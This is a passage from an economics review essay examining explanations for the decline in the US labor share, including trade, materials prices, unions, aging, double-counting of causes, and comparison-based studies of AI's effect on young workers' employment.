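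To address reverse causation, vom Lehn (2018), in *Understanding the decline in the U.S. labor share*, used China's exports to other high-income countries. If Chinese furniture makers sell more in those countries too, the cause is probably their own growing efficiency rather than a weakness specific to American furniture makers. He found that labor's share fell more in industries where imports grew more. According to vom Lehn, imports lowered labor's share by replacing routine jobs, but they cannot explain why it fell faster after 2000. Abdih and Danninger, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, also found that trade contributed to the decline, but less than the automation of routine tasks did. In their data, industries whose jobs would be easiest to move abroad did not lose more labor share than others.

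The results within manufacturing are less favorable to the trade explanation. When Autor and colleagues added Chinese imports to their study of superstar firms, they found no evidence that labor's share had fallen more in the industries where those imports grew most. Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman (2026), in *Intermediate Input Prices and the Labor Share*, also found no relationship across 361 narrowly defined manufacturing industries. A factory that loses sales to imports cuts its payroll, but its value added shrinks too, so labor's share need not change. Tougher competition may even raise labor's share by reducing markups.

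These findings may be compatible with those of Elsby and colleagues, who compared industries across the whole economy. Manufacturing faced more import competition than most services, and its labor share also fell unusually far. A comparison that includes both sectors could therefore find a relationship between imports and labor's share even if something else, such as automation, caused the fall. Import competition clearly eliminated manufacturing jobs, but the claim that it explains most of the fall in labor's share is weak.

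### Dearer materials

Globalization may have mattered more through the price of raw materials. Demand from China and other emerging economies drove up commodity prices in the 2000s, and Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman argue that this lowered labor's share in the United States. Value added excludes the cost of materials, so this effect is surprising. The effect depends on firms keeping profit at a constant percentage of sales.

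The bakery has sales of $500,000 and costs of $470,000, including $200,000 for flour and other inputs. If those inputs become 50% more expensive and the baker cannot use less of them, her costs rise to $570,000. To keep profit at 6% of sales, she raises prices until her sales reach about $606,000. Value added is now $306,000 and pay is still $180,000, so labor's share falls from 60% to a little under 59%. The share falls because the baker earns the same markup over cost on more expensive inputs.

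The general formula for a small change is

*% change in labor share = −(1 − σₘ) × π/(1 − π) × M/Y × % change in the price of materials*

where *σₘ* is the elasticity of substitution between materials and the combination of labor and capital, *π* is profit as a fraction of sales, and *M/Y* is spending on materials relative to value added. Labor's share falls only if *σₘ* is below 1 and firms make a profit.

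To test this, Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman identified the commodities each manufacturing industry depended on in 1997 and tracked their world prices from 1991 to 2016. They treated these prices as beyond the control of any single American industry. A 1% rise in the price of materials lowered labor's share by about 0.23% in an industry with average spending on materials. They found similar results using the 1970s oil shock and natural disasters in commodity-exporting countries. They estimate that materials prices account for about a third of the changes in labor's share in recent decades, and for 25% to 33% of its fall in manufacturing in the 2000s.

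This explanation fits the timing better than most of its rivals. The relative price of materials was fairly stable in the 1980s and 1990s and then rose sharply in the 2000s, just when labor's share dropped. It also fits some differences between countries. Materials became much more expensive relative to other goods in the United States and Japan, where manufacturing's labor share fell, but not in Europe, where the share was relatively stable.

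The size of the effect is harder to accept. By the formula, even if firms could not economize on materials at all, an effect of 0.23% would require profit of about 16% of sales, twice the figure that De Loecker and colleagues calculated for listed companies in 2016. The manufacturing data omit some purchased inputs and labor costs, which makes profit look larger and may explain part of the gap. The estimated effect also shrinks by more than a third when the analysis allows each industry its own long-run trend.

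Schoefer and a co-author find instead that labor and purchased inputs are substitutes in growing firms, with an elasticity above 1. If so, more expensive materials would raise labor's share. They argue that firms shifted spending from labor to purchased inputs because labor had become relatively more costly to expand. The materials explanation is promising, particularly for the 2000s, but it depends on an elasticity that economists have not agreed on.

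### Unions and the division of profit

A union can raise labor's share by winning part of a firm's profit. If the bakery's workers negotiated for half of its $30,000 profit, their pay would rise to $195,000 and their share to 65%. If they later lost the union and the extra pay, their share would return to 60%, with no change in the price of bread or how it is made. An economist who calculated the markup by dividing labor's output elasticity, 0.667, by its share of value added would see the markup rise from 1.03 to 1.11 and might conclude that the bakery had gained power over its customers.

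Unions can also affect workers who do not belong to them. Under pattern bargaining, firms without a union match the terms of the main union contracts in their industry. Other nonunion firms pay more to discourage their workers from organizing. But a union that sets a higher wage and leaves hiring to firms raises labor's share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1.

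Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* (2020) that labor's share fell mainly because workers lost this bargaining power. Union membership among private-sector workers fell from about a third at its peak in the 1950s to 24% in 1973 and 6% in 2019. Stansbury and Summers also blame the declining real value of the minimum wage, pressure from shareholders to cut labor costs, and outsourcing.

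"The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis", a 2020 paper by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, estimates workers' "labor rents", meaning pay above what similar workers earn elsewhere. It adds up the extra pay of union members, employees at large firms, and workers in high-paying industries such as mining and telecommunications. These rents fell from 12% of the net value added of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, enough to explain the entire decline in the net labor share. Industries where rents fell more also tended to have larger declines in labor's share and larger increases in profitability.

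Part of that relationship is built into the calculation. Labor rents are a portion of pay, and both are measured as shares of value added, so anything that reduces pay relative to value added tends to lower both shares. If a machine doubled a factory's value added without changing its payroll, rents would halve as a share of value added even if the workers had lost no bargaining power. The weaker-bargaining explanation also fits poorly with Kehrig and Vincent's finding that the manufacturing plants with the lowest labor shares paid ordinary wages.

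Stansbury and Summers have a better argument, which is that high profits alongside low unemployment suggest workers lost bargaining power. If firms had instead gained power over their customers, we would expect them to restrict output and hire fewer people. A loss of worker bargaining power would also raise profits, but it would make hiring cheaper. Unemployment was below 5% for nearly half of the years from 1997 to 2019, with little sign of rising inflation.

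The timing is a problem for any explanation based on unions. Elsby and colleagues report that union contracts covered 14.6% of private nonagricultural workers in 1987, when the sustained fall in labor's share was only beginning. By then, about half of the decline in unions since 1973 had already happened. Bargaining power might have declined later than membership did, but that would be difficult to verify.

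### The Wagner Act and the war

The best evidence that unions can change labor's share comes from the period when they were growing. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, used opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, to estimate union membership in each state from the 1930s onward. They then studied two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a legal right to organize, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defense contracts.

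These national policies affected some states much more than others. Farber and colleagues measured how much they affected each state by the number of workers who joined unions through the new procedures between 1935 and 1938, and by the value of defense contracts from 1940 to 1945. Union membership and labor's share both rose more in the states most affected. A 10-point increase in the percentage of workers in unions raised labor's share by 3.3 percentage points, or 2.3 points without Michigan, the state that both policies affected most.

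Defense spending might have raised labor's share by itself, so Farber and colleagues also looked at the Korean War. Mostly the same states received defense contracts, but this time the government did not require firms to accept unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed as it had during the Second World War. This makes it much more likely that unions, rather than military production, caused the earlier change.

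The implications for the later decline in labor's share are less clear. In Farber and colleagues' data, union membership fell by about 12 percentage points between 1968 and 2014. If the wartime estimates also hold in reverse, that would have lowered labor's share by 3 to 4 points, a large part of the actual fall. But when they compared states over the whole period since the late 1930s, a 10-point change in membership went with a change of only 0.4 to 0.6 points in labor's share, which implies a loss of about 0.5 to 0.7 points. They urge "extreme caution" in applying the wartime results to other periods, with good reason, since unions in the wartime period were organizing the country's largest companies, including General Motors and U.S. Steel.

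Technology and trade may also have weakened unions. Grossman and Oberfield review several ways this could happen. New technology can give skilled workers better prospects elsewhere, so they have less reason to bargain alongside unskilled workers, and employers can threaten to move production abroad. In the industry comparison by Elsby and colleagues, declining union coverage could account for 1.5 points of the fall in the payroll share, though the estimate was imprecise. Once they allowed for imports, the estimated effect of unions fell to almost zero.

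Stansbury and Summers reply that unions declined at similar rates in industries with very different exposure to trade and technology, and declined more in the United States than in many other rich countries. That is good reason to think labor law and its enforcement mattered too. If so, weaker unions were partly an independent cause and partly a way technology and trade affected pay.

### Employers' power over wages

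Even without a union, an employer can pay workers less than they add to revenue only if those workers have few good alternatives. Economists call the ability to do this monopsony power. If the bakery and the bread factory were the only employers of bakers in town and they merged, a baker could no longer use an offer from one to get a raise from the other.

Employers do have power over wages. Grossman and Oberfield cite one study in which mergers that increased the concentration of local employers reduced wages, and another in which hospital mergers slowed wage growth for skilled staff, though less where unions were strong. But this power can explain a falling labor share only if it has grown. Most of the studies they review find that local employer concentration has fallen over the past few decades, and one finds it stable or slightly higher. Stansbury and Summers agree that local concentration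 has fallen. Employers may have become more powerful in other ways, for example because unions no longer restrain them, but there is little evidence that workers have fewer employers to choose from.

### An older workforce

Glover and Short, who disputed the effect of cheaper capital, attribute part of the decline to an aging workforce. Older workers change jobs less often, so their employers have less need to match outside offers, and the gap between what workers produce and what they earn may widen with age. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Glover and Short found that labor's share fell more in industries whose workforces aged more. They calculate that aging accounts for 59% of the US decline since 1980.

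That figure is probably too high. When an industry stops hiring, perhaps because it is automating or losing sales to imports, its workforce gets older. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) also found larger declines in labor's share in countries that were aging faster, but they attribute this to robots, which firms adopt when middle-aged production workers become scarce. Aging may therefore lower labor's share by encouraging automation rather than by weakening workers' bargaining position.

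### Other shocks in 2025 and 2026

Aging and the decline of unions are too gradual to explain a drop in labor's share within a year, but several forces that can act quickly were present during the AI boom. Talking Points Memo lists tariffs, limits on immigration, the war in Iran and the resulting rise in fuel prices, cuts to federal employment, and corporate tax cuts.

Energy prices are the most plausible of these explanations for a lower labor share in 2026. Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman estimate that a 7% rise in the relative price of materials, which include energy, would lower the share in an average manufacturing industry by 1.6%. The share for all nonfarm business also fell by 1.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The effect on the total would be smaller than in manufacturing, because most other businesses use fewer materials. But higher oil prices also lower the share by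 raising the value added of American oil producers more than their payrolls. Elsby and colleagues left oil and gas extraction out of their comparison of equipment prices because the price of oil almost completely determines the industry's payroll share.

Tariffs make imported materials more expensive, which by the same reasoning lowers labor's share, but they could eventually raise it if labor-intensive work returned from abroad. Tariffs can also lower the recorded share without changing pay or profit, because value added includes taxes on production and imports. If importers pass a tariff on in their prices, recorded value added rises and labor's share of it falls.

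Cuts to federal employment can affect the Commerce Department's figure for the whole economy, but they do not directly affect the BLS series, which excludes general government. The cuts may also hold down private-sector wages if former federal employees compete for private-sector jobs. Corporate tax cuts do not directly change the labor share, which compares pay with income before profits tax, but they can encourage business owners to report their pay as profit.

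Immigration is more disputed. William Beach, a former BLS commissioner, told Talking Points Memo that the removal of immigrants had halved labor force growth and so slowed the growth of total compensation. The historian Joseph McCartin rightly replied that the missing workers were not producing anything either, so a smaller workforce reduces output as well as pay. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, as most estimates suggest, scarcer labor should raise labor's share. Immigration limits are therefore a doubtful explanation for the record lows, but their effects could still be mistaken for those of AI. If employment barely grows while output keeps rising, AI can appear to be replacing workers when employers may just have fewer people to hire.

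## Why the explanations add up to more than the fall

Published estimates suggest that automation, market power, trade and weaker bargaining could each account for much of the fall in labor's share. Grossman and Oberfield put the total in the published research at three or four times the actual decline. The table lists some of the best-known estimates, as implied by their authors' figures and without adjusting for any objections. They cover different countries, periods and measures of the labor share, so their sum gives only a rough idea of the excess.

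| Explanation | Portion of the decline | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed pay of the self-employed | about 33% | US nonfarm business, to 2010–12 | Elsby and colleagues |
| Cheaper capital | about 50% | Corporations in 59 countries, 1975–2012 | Karabarbounis and Neiman |
| Automation and too few new tasks | nearly 100% | US, 1987–2017 | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
| Concentration of sales | about 50% | US payroll relative to sales, outside finance | Autor and colleagues |
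| Higher markups | over 100% | US nonfinancial corporations, 1984–2014 | Barkai |
| Imports | about 85% | US payroll share, 1987–2011 | Elsby and colleagues |
| Weaker worker bargaining | 100% | Net share, US nonfinancial corporations, 1980s–2010s | Stansbury and Summers |
| Aging workforce | 59% | US since 1980 | Glover and Short |

If the markup estimate counts as 100%, the rows add up to almost six times the decline. Economists also keep producing new estimates. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, for example, attribute about a third of the fall to business owners who relabelled their pay as profit, according to *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* in the newsletter econjared.

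Some of the excess comes from overestimating individual causes. But even if cheaper capital explains only about 20% of the decline and markups about a third, in line with later criticism of both estimates, the explanations still add up to almost five times the decline. Grossman and Oberfield suggest two further reasons for the excess.

### One cause counted five times

Most studies measure a proximate cause, such as higher markups, that has a deeper cause. Cheaper computing, for example, lets firms automate clerks' work with software. Large companies gain most, so their industries become more concentrated, and their lead over rivals lets them charge higher markups. Cheaper communication also makes it easier to run a factory abroad, so firms move work offshore, and the threat of moving more weakens unions. Five teams of economists could each study one of these changes and conclude that it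 lowered labor's share, even though all five were measuring effects of the same event.

Suppose that cheap computing reaches retailing but not restaurants, and that labor's share falls by 10 points in retailing and stays the same in restaurants. In retailing, automation, concentration, markups and imports also rise and unions shrink, while none of these changes in restaurants. If five economists each compare the two industries using a different one of these measures, each will attribute all 10 points to that measure, and together their studies will explain 50 points. A single comparison that included all five measures could not divide the 10 points among them, because they all changed together.

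Lashkari and co-authors (2021), whose work Grossman and Oberfield review, studied how cheaper computing affected French firms. Larger firms used more hardware and software per unit of output. In a model fitted to the data, falling computing costs accounted for about half of the shift toward firms with low labor shares between 1995 and 2007, and about half of the rise in labor's share within firms. On balance, cheaper computing did not lower France's labor share. A study of concentration alone would have measured the shift between firms but missed the offsetting rise within them.

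The links can also run the other way. Holmes and co-authors (2012) suggest that unions obstruct automation, in which case the decline of unions led firms to automate more. Hopenhayn and co-authors (2018) attribute large firms' growing share of the economy to slower population growth. Fewer new firms start up, so older firms make up more of the economy, and these tend to be larger and pay workers a smaller share of their revenue. If they are right, slower population growth caused some of the fall in labor's share that economists attribute to superstar firms.

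Proximate causes are still worth knowing, because a government can block a merger without knowing why the industry became concentrated. But researchers need to establish that two estimates measure separate causes before adding them together.

### Looking only for forces that lower the share

If some forces lowered labor's share by 15 points and others raised it by 9, the share would fall by 6 points. Economists who studied only the downward forces could measure each one correctly and still explain two and a half times the fall. Grossman and Oberfield suspect that something like this has happened, though they do not try to measure it. They suggest that a researcher trying to explain the decline may abandon a mechanism that turns out to raise labor's share, and that journals may be less interested in publishing it.

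There is some evidence that other forces pushed labor's share up. Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, found signs that capital and labor are complements, so growth in capital per worker may have raised labor's share. Hubmer's work on equipment prices also accounts for people shifting their spending toward labor-intensive goods as they become richer, which helps him explain why the share was stable before 1980.

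Grossman and Oberfield also expect slower forces to pull the share back when it moves too far. Inventors look for ways to save on whichever input has become expensive, and young people train for skills that have become scarce. In a column about their review, they took the share's modest recovery, to about 58% in 2020, as a reason not to be too pessimistic. The share has since fallen to 53.0%. If these forces exist, they have been too slow or too weak to prevent another decline.

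### When two causes interact

Even correct estimates of two separate causes can add up to more than the total fall in labor's share. Suppose a new machine costs $10,000 a year and lets the bakery cut its pay from $180,000 to $120,000, a net saving of $50,000. If a rival bakery installs the same machine, competition forces both to pass the saving on to customers. The first bakery's value added falls from $300,000 to $250,000, and its labor share falls from 60% to 48%.

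If the rival has closed, the baker can keep her prices the same. Her value added stays at $300,000, so the labor share is 40%. Without the machine, the rival's closure would have changed nothing, because a supermarket sells bread from elsewhere at the current price and the baker would lose customers if she charged more.

| Labor share | Rival open | Rival closed |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 60% | 60% |
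| Machine | 48% | 40% |

The two changes together lower labor's share by 20 points. Removing the machine alone would restore all 20, so it is responsible for 100% of the fall. Keeping the machine but reopening the rival would restore 8 points, or 40%. Both figures are correct, and they add up to 140%. Introducing the changes one at a time gives effects that total 20 points, but the split depends on the order. The machine accounts for 12 points if it comes first and all 20 if it comes second, and the rival's closure accounts for the rest.

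Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which 35 of every 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos develop lung cancer. Without smoking, 30 of those cases (86%) would not have occurred, and without asbestos, 25 (71%) would not have. The percentages add up to 157% because the 21 cases that required both exposures are counted twice.

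Markups in different industries may interact too. Herrendorf and Bridgman, in *Labor Share, Markups, and Input-Output Linkages*, conclude that rising markups were the main cause of the US decline and that links between suppliers and customers amplified them. When a flour mill raises its markup, the baker adds her own markup to the more expensive flour, so the effect of each markup depends on the other.

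### Estimating the causes together

Economists can avoid overcounting by putting several causes into one model and dividing the decline among them. Farhi and Gourio (2018) compared the US economy of 1984–2000 with that of 2001–16 using nine quantities, including the markup, the supply of savings, the risk of a crisis and the pace of technological progress. Each quantity's contribution can depend on the order in which the quantities are changed, so they averaged it over every possible order. For the bakery, this method gives the machine 16 points and the closure 4.

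Farhi and Gourio found that the share of income not going to labor rose from 29.9% to 34.0%. Higher markups accounted for practically all of the increase, and changes in technology accounted for none. But their model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so labor's share can change only if the markup or labor's output elasticity changes. They infer both from an estimate of the return that investors require, much as Barkai did, although they allow for risk differently. Averaging over the orders in which the causes are changed divides the credit fairly among the causes in a model, but the model may still include the wrong causes.

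Bergholt and colleagues also estimated several causes together, but used changes over time in US data. They found that automation was the main cause, and that rising markups were important in the last 20 years. So researchers who make the contributions add up still disagree about which was largest.

### Slower growth as the cause

*The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) attributes the fall to slow growth, whereas most technological explanations attribute it to rapid change. In their model, a productivity slowdown lowers interest rates by more than it lowers wage growth. Future earnings then count for more relative to current ones, so people acquire more education for any given amount of capital. Skilled workers use more machinery than unskilled workers, so capital becomes scarcer relative to the demand for it. If the elasticity of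 substitution is below 1, this scarcity raises capital's share of income and lowers labor's.

The published version, Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares*, puts more emphasis on what determines shares in the long run. It contains this formula:

*dθ = (1 − σ)θ × dR/R + σφ × (Fₕ/F) × dh*

Here *θ* is capital's share in an economy without profit, *R* is the yearly cost of capital and *h* is workers' level of skill. *φ* measures how strongly capital and skill complement each other, and *Fₕ/F* is the proportional gain in output from a little more skill. If *σ* is below 1, a lower cost of capital reduces capital's share, but in the model the increase in skill raises it by more.

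The formula gives another reason to doubt Karabarbounis and Neiman's elasticity of 1.25. Education increased in many of the countries they studied while capital was getting cheaper. A comparison that leaves out education attributes its effect to cheaper capital, and so overestimates *σ*.

In Equitable Growth's *The productivity slowdown and labor's income share*, the same economists calculate that a one-percentage-point drop in annual growth lowers labor's share by at least 1.5 points. Their preferred estimates are 4.6 and 5.9 points, depending on which kind of technological progress slows. Since they put the US decline at five or six points, slower growth could explain most or all of it.

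The theory fits a worldwide slowdown, but the timing fits less well. By the estimates cited, US productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, about three decades before the largest drop in labor's share. The calculation compares two long-run states, so it does not establish how quickly the share should have responded. Its result also depends on how strongly capital and skill complement each other, a value set partly by assumption and partly from differences between US states and industries. Slow growth may also be only a proximate cause. Grossman and Oberfield cite two studies in which a one-time improvement in information technology leads to a later slowdown, which would make the slowdown a sixth effect of cheaper computing.

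If the theory is right, an AI boom should eventually raise labor's share. A permanent increase in productivity growth of one percentage point would raise the share by roughly 5 points, if faster growth has as large an effect as slower growth. A falling share in 2026 does not refute this, because a change in schooling takes decades to reach the whole workforce. But the model assumes that technology makes capital and workers more productive, and it leaves out machines that take over workers' tasks, so it may be a poor guide to AI that can do the work of educated people.

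### Where the reviews disagree

Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes Karabarbounis's 2024 review in that journal on his blog, Conversable Economist (2024). Karabarbounis agrees with Grossman and Oberfield that there is "no strong consensus yet about the deeper causes", but he considers two explanations more likely than the rest: automation, and changes in product markets, meaning the growth of large firms and possibly of their markups. Taylor adds that an explanation has to work across countries, and that the decline of American unions does little to explain a falling labor share in Italy or India.

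Grossman and Oberfield are more reluctant to rank the causes. Labor's share fell worldwide, but productivity growth also slowed worldwide, so the breadth of the decline does not single out automation or product markets as the cause. They also doubt that technology and market power can be separated. If new technology helps large firms most, it also increases their market power, and the answer to whether technology or market power was responsible "might well be 'yes'", meaning both.

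In *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector*, Bazot and Guerreiro (2025) attribute the fall over the past three decades mainly to two changes: machines took over tasks, and income above the competitive return to labor or capital moved from workers to owners. They find no long-term effect from the ordinary substitution of capital for labor. Their results support Karabarbounis on automation but give workers' loss of bargaining power a larger role than he does.

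### What a claim about AI has to compare

The choice between AI and market power as explanations may be a false one for the same reason. If the bakery's machine is an AI system, AI lowered labor's share by 20 points compared with a town where the rival had closed but nobody had AI. The rival's closure lowered it by 8 points compared with a town where both bakeries had AI. An economist could defend either number, but only after naming the comparison town.

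Public claims about AI's effect often don't specify the alternative they are comparing against. In June, S&P Global (2026) reported that technological change, particularly the growth of AI, had been a leading contributor to the decline in labor's share since the pandemic. An analyst from Navy Federal, a credit union, said that companies' heavy spending on AI and data storage had tilted the economy toward capital. The alternative might be a world in which nobody built large AI models, in which case AI's contribution depends on whether companies would have invested the money elsewhere or not at all. Or it might be a world with the same AI but more competition, where customers received more of the gains through lower prices.

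Heavy spending on data centers is not enough to explain a fall in labor's share, because more capital per worker raises that share when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1. An economist who blames AI would have to show that AI took over workers' tasks or increased profits.

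## Why comparisons between firms or places can mislead about the whole economy

Economists usually try to isolate a technology's effect by comparing firms, industries, occupations or regions that use it to different degrees. The comparison removes anything that affects all of them equally, such as a recession or a rise in energy prices, but that includes any effect of the technology that they all share. If AI raised wages by 2% at every firm, including firms that never used it, a comparison between firms would not show the increase. Economists call this omitted effect the missing intercept.

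### How the common part disappears

A typical study fits a straight line to the data:

*change at a firm = α + β × the firm's exposure + other factors*

The slope, *β*, is the extra change at a firm with one more unit of exposure to the technology. The intercept, *α*, is the change at a firm with no exposure. It combines the effects of the recession, the energy prices and whatever the technology did to the whole economy, and the comparison gives no way to separate them. Multiplying *β* by average exposure therefore gives the national effect only if the technology contributed nothing to *α*.

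Grossman and Oberfield show how large the error can be for labor's share. They consider a technology that makes workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks, which economists call labor-augmenting. Suppose new software lets each employee of a firm do 10% more work per hour. At an unchanged wage, each unit of work costs the firm about 10% less. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 0.65, the firm uses about 6.5% more work relative to capital. Because the price of work falls by more than the quantity rises, the firm's spending on labor falls by about 3.5% relative to its spending on capital. A labor share of 65% would drop by about 0.8 percentage points, to 64.2%.

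If every firm gets the software, however, wages rise. Workers now produce more than they cost, so firms try to hire more of them and bid up their pay. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the old rate of return, wages end up 10% higher in the long run. A given amount of work then costs what it did before the software, and labor's share is back at 65%.

One formula covers both steps:

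*% change in (labor share / capital share) = (1 − σ) × ω − (1 − σ) × a*

Here *σ* is the elasticity, *a* is the percentage gain in work per hour at the firm, and *ω* is the percentage rise in the wage, which is the same for all firms. The first term is the intercept and the second contains the slope. Comparing firms gives the correct slope, −0.35, but leaves out the first term, which cancels the second when *ω* equals the average of *a*.

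The same thing happens if only some firms adopt the software. In the table, half the economy gains 20% and the other half gains nothing, so the average gain is still 10%.

| Approximate change in labor share, points | Adopters | Other firms | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before wages adjust | −1.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| After wages rise by 10% | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

The other firms' labor share rises because they have to pay the higher wage for the same work. In both rows, adopters' labor share ends up 1.6 points below that of the other firms. An economist who saw only that gap could not tell whether labor's national share had fallen by 0.8 points or not at all.

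The effects cancel completely only for some kinds of technology. In Grossman and Oberfield's general formula, a 1% gain in total factor productivity (TFP) raises wages by 1% divided by labor's share, or about 1.5%. With an elasticity of 0.65, that adds only about 0.12 points to the labor share. A machine that displaces many workers but saves little money therefore lowers the national share by nearly as much as the comparison suggests. Wages may also take years to catch up, and the share can stay low until they do.

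Automation can affect the whole economy through channels other than wages. Grossman and Oberfield point out that automation in a few industries can raise the pay of skilled workers everywhere, which encourages young people to get more education and so changes labor's share in all industries. AI data centers could also raise the price of electricity for businesses that use no AI.

### A second look at the automation estimate

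Grossman and Oberfield apply this reasoning to Autor and Salomons, who attributed a fall of about 7 points in labor's share across 19 countries to automation. Autor and Salomons compared industries by their TFP growth and estimated a coefficient of −0.579. Grossman and Oberfield ask what the coefficient would have been if all technological progress had been labor-augmenting, which would have left the national share unchanged.

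Because labor is 65% of costs, a 1% rise in TFP requires a gain in work per hour of 1/0.65, or about 1.54%. Multiplying by the slope of −0.35 gives the prediction:

*(σ − 1)/θ = −0.35/0.65 = −0.54*

where *θ* is labor's share. Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the estimate of −0.579 is consistent with virtually all productivity growth having been labor-augmenting. On that reading, the 7-point effect could disappear almost completely once wages had adjusted.

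The −0.54 and the −0.579 may not be in the same unit. The −0.54 is the change in the ratio of labor's share to capital's share. For the percentage change in labor's share alone, the theory predicts 35% of that, or −0.19. Grossman and Oberfield report Autor and Salomons' results as percentage changes in labor's share. If the −0.579 is also in that unit, it is three times what labor-augmenting progress would produce, and rising wages would cancel only about a third of the estimated effect. The objection is still a good reason to think that 7 points is too high, but it does not prove that automation had no effect.

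### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known studies of AI and employment also rely on comparisons. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains that several of them combine employment data with a measure of each occupation's exposure, meaning the extent to which AI could do its tasks. Exposure differs from adoption, which is whether and how much anyone uses AI.

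*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows a fixed group of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

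Workers changing occupations could produce most of that 19% gap, so it should not be read as a 19% loss of jobs. Exposed occupations employed about 57 of every 100 workers in this age group in 2022. If AI had led five of those 57 to take less exposed jobs, exposed employment would have fallen to 52 and other employment would have risen from 43 to 48. The same calculation would then give a gap of 18%, although nobody had lost work. Each person who moves counts twice, as a loss in the exposed group and a gain in the comparison group.

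The age group's actual total employment fell by 1.9%, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11%. So young workers fell behind, and moves into less exposed jobs did not fully make up the difference. It is less clear whether AI was responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, and they report evidence on both sides.

The timing and pattern favor AI as the explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving their jobs. It appeared mainly in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, to do tasks for them, rather than in those where they mostly used it to help with their own work. Workers over 30 in the same occupations had no comparable decline, which is hard to explain by a general slump in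 office work.

Education accounts for part of the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the proportion of graduates in each occupation. The smaller estimate is better if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but the larger one is better if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what formal education teaches. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and begun to lose those gains before ChatGPT's release, though by late 2022 they were back to about where they had been before the boom.

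The pattern is much weaker in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ADP gap was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, but in education, health and public administration the survey shows exposed occupations doing much better than the rest. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

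Another possible reason is that ADP's sample contains few very small firms. If large companies stopped hiring young programmers and small ones hired them instead, the payroll data would show the loss but not the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned about this. They also find no sign of widespread job losses, since total employment in their sample grew by about 6% and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. This growth doesn't rule out an effect of AI on total employment, because nobody knows how fast employment would have grown without AI.

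The gap can be roughly converted into a change in labor's share. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 jobs for every 100 that the firms had in 2022. If all those jobs had paid the average wage and had disappeared from the economy without reducing output, labor's share would have fallen by about 0.6 points from 53% over three and a half years. The true figure should be lower, because young workers earn less than average. But the calculation assumes that AI did not change anyone else's pay or output, and a comparison of occupations cannot test that assumption.

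### Missing hires and lost jobs in France

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in French hiring. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

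Press reports turned these results into national totals. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) claimed in its headline that AI was destroying 75,000 permanent jobs a year. But hiring can fall without any jobs being lost. If a company with 100 employees normally replaces 20 of them a year and then only 15 leave, it hires 25% fewer people and still has 100 employees. Attributing the whole shortfall to AI also requires an assumption about how many people firms would have hired without it. If that assumption is based on hiring in less exposed occupations, workers who moved into those occupations are again counted twice.

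Remote work is a possible confounder because it varies with AI exposure and also affects hiring. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate. Companies might hire fewer beginners for these jobs because beginners are hard to train remotely. In the American payroll data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that allowing for it considerably weakened the link between AI and hiring in data from online professional profiles and job postings.

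AI can also affect national employment when employment changes by the same percentage at heavy AI users and other firms. AI could let heavy users operate with fewer workers, while their rivals cut jobs because they lost customers to those firms. If employment fell by the same percentage in both groups, the comparison would show no difference, just as it would if AI had no effect on any firm.

The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that empirical studies "cannot determine the total effect of AI on employment" because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. More time and wider adoption would make differences between firms easier to measure, but those differences would still leave out any effect shared by all firms (the missing intercept). If every firm eventually used AI to a similar degree, there would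 also be no unexposed firms left to compare with.

### When the firms that adopt AI grow

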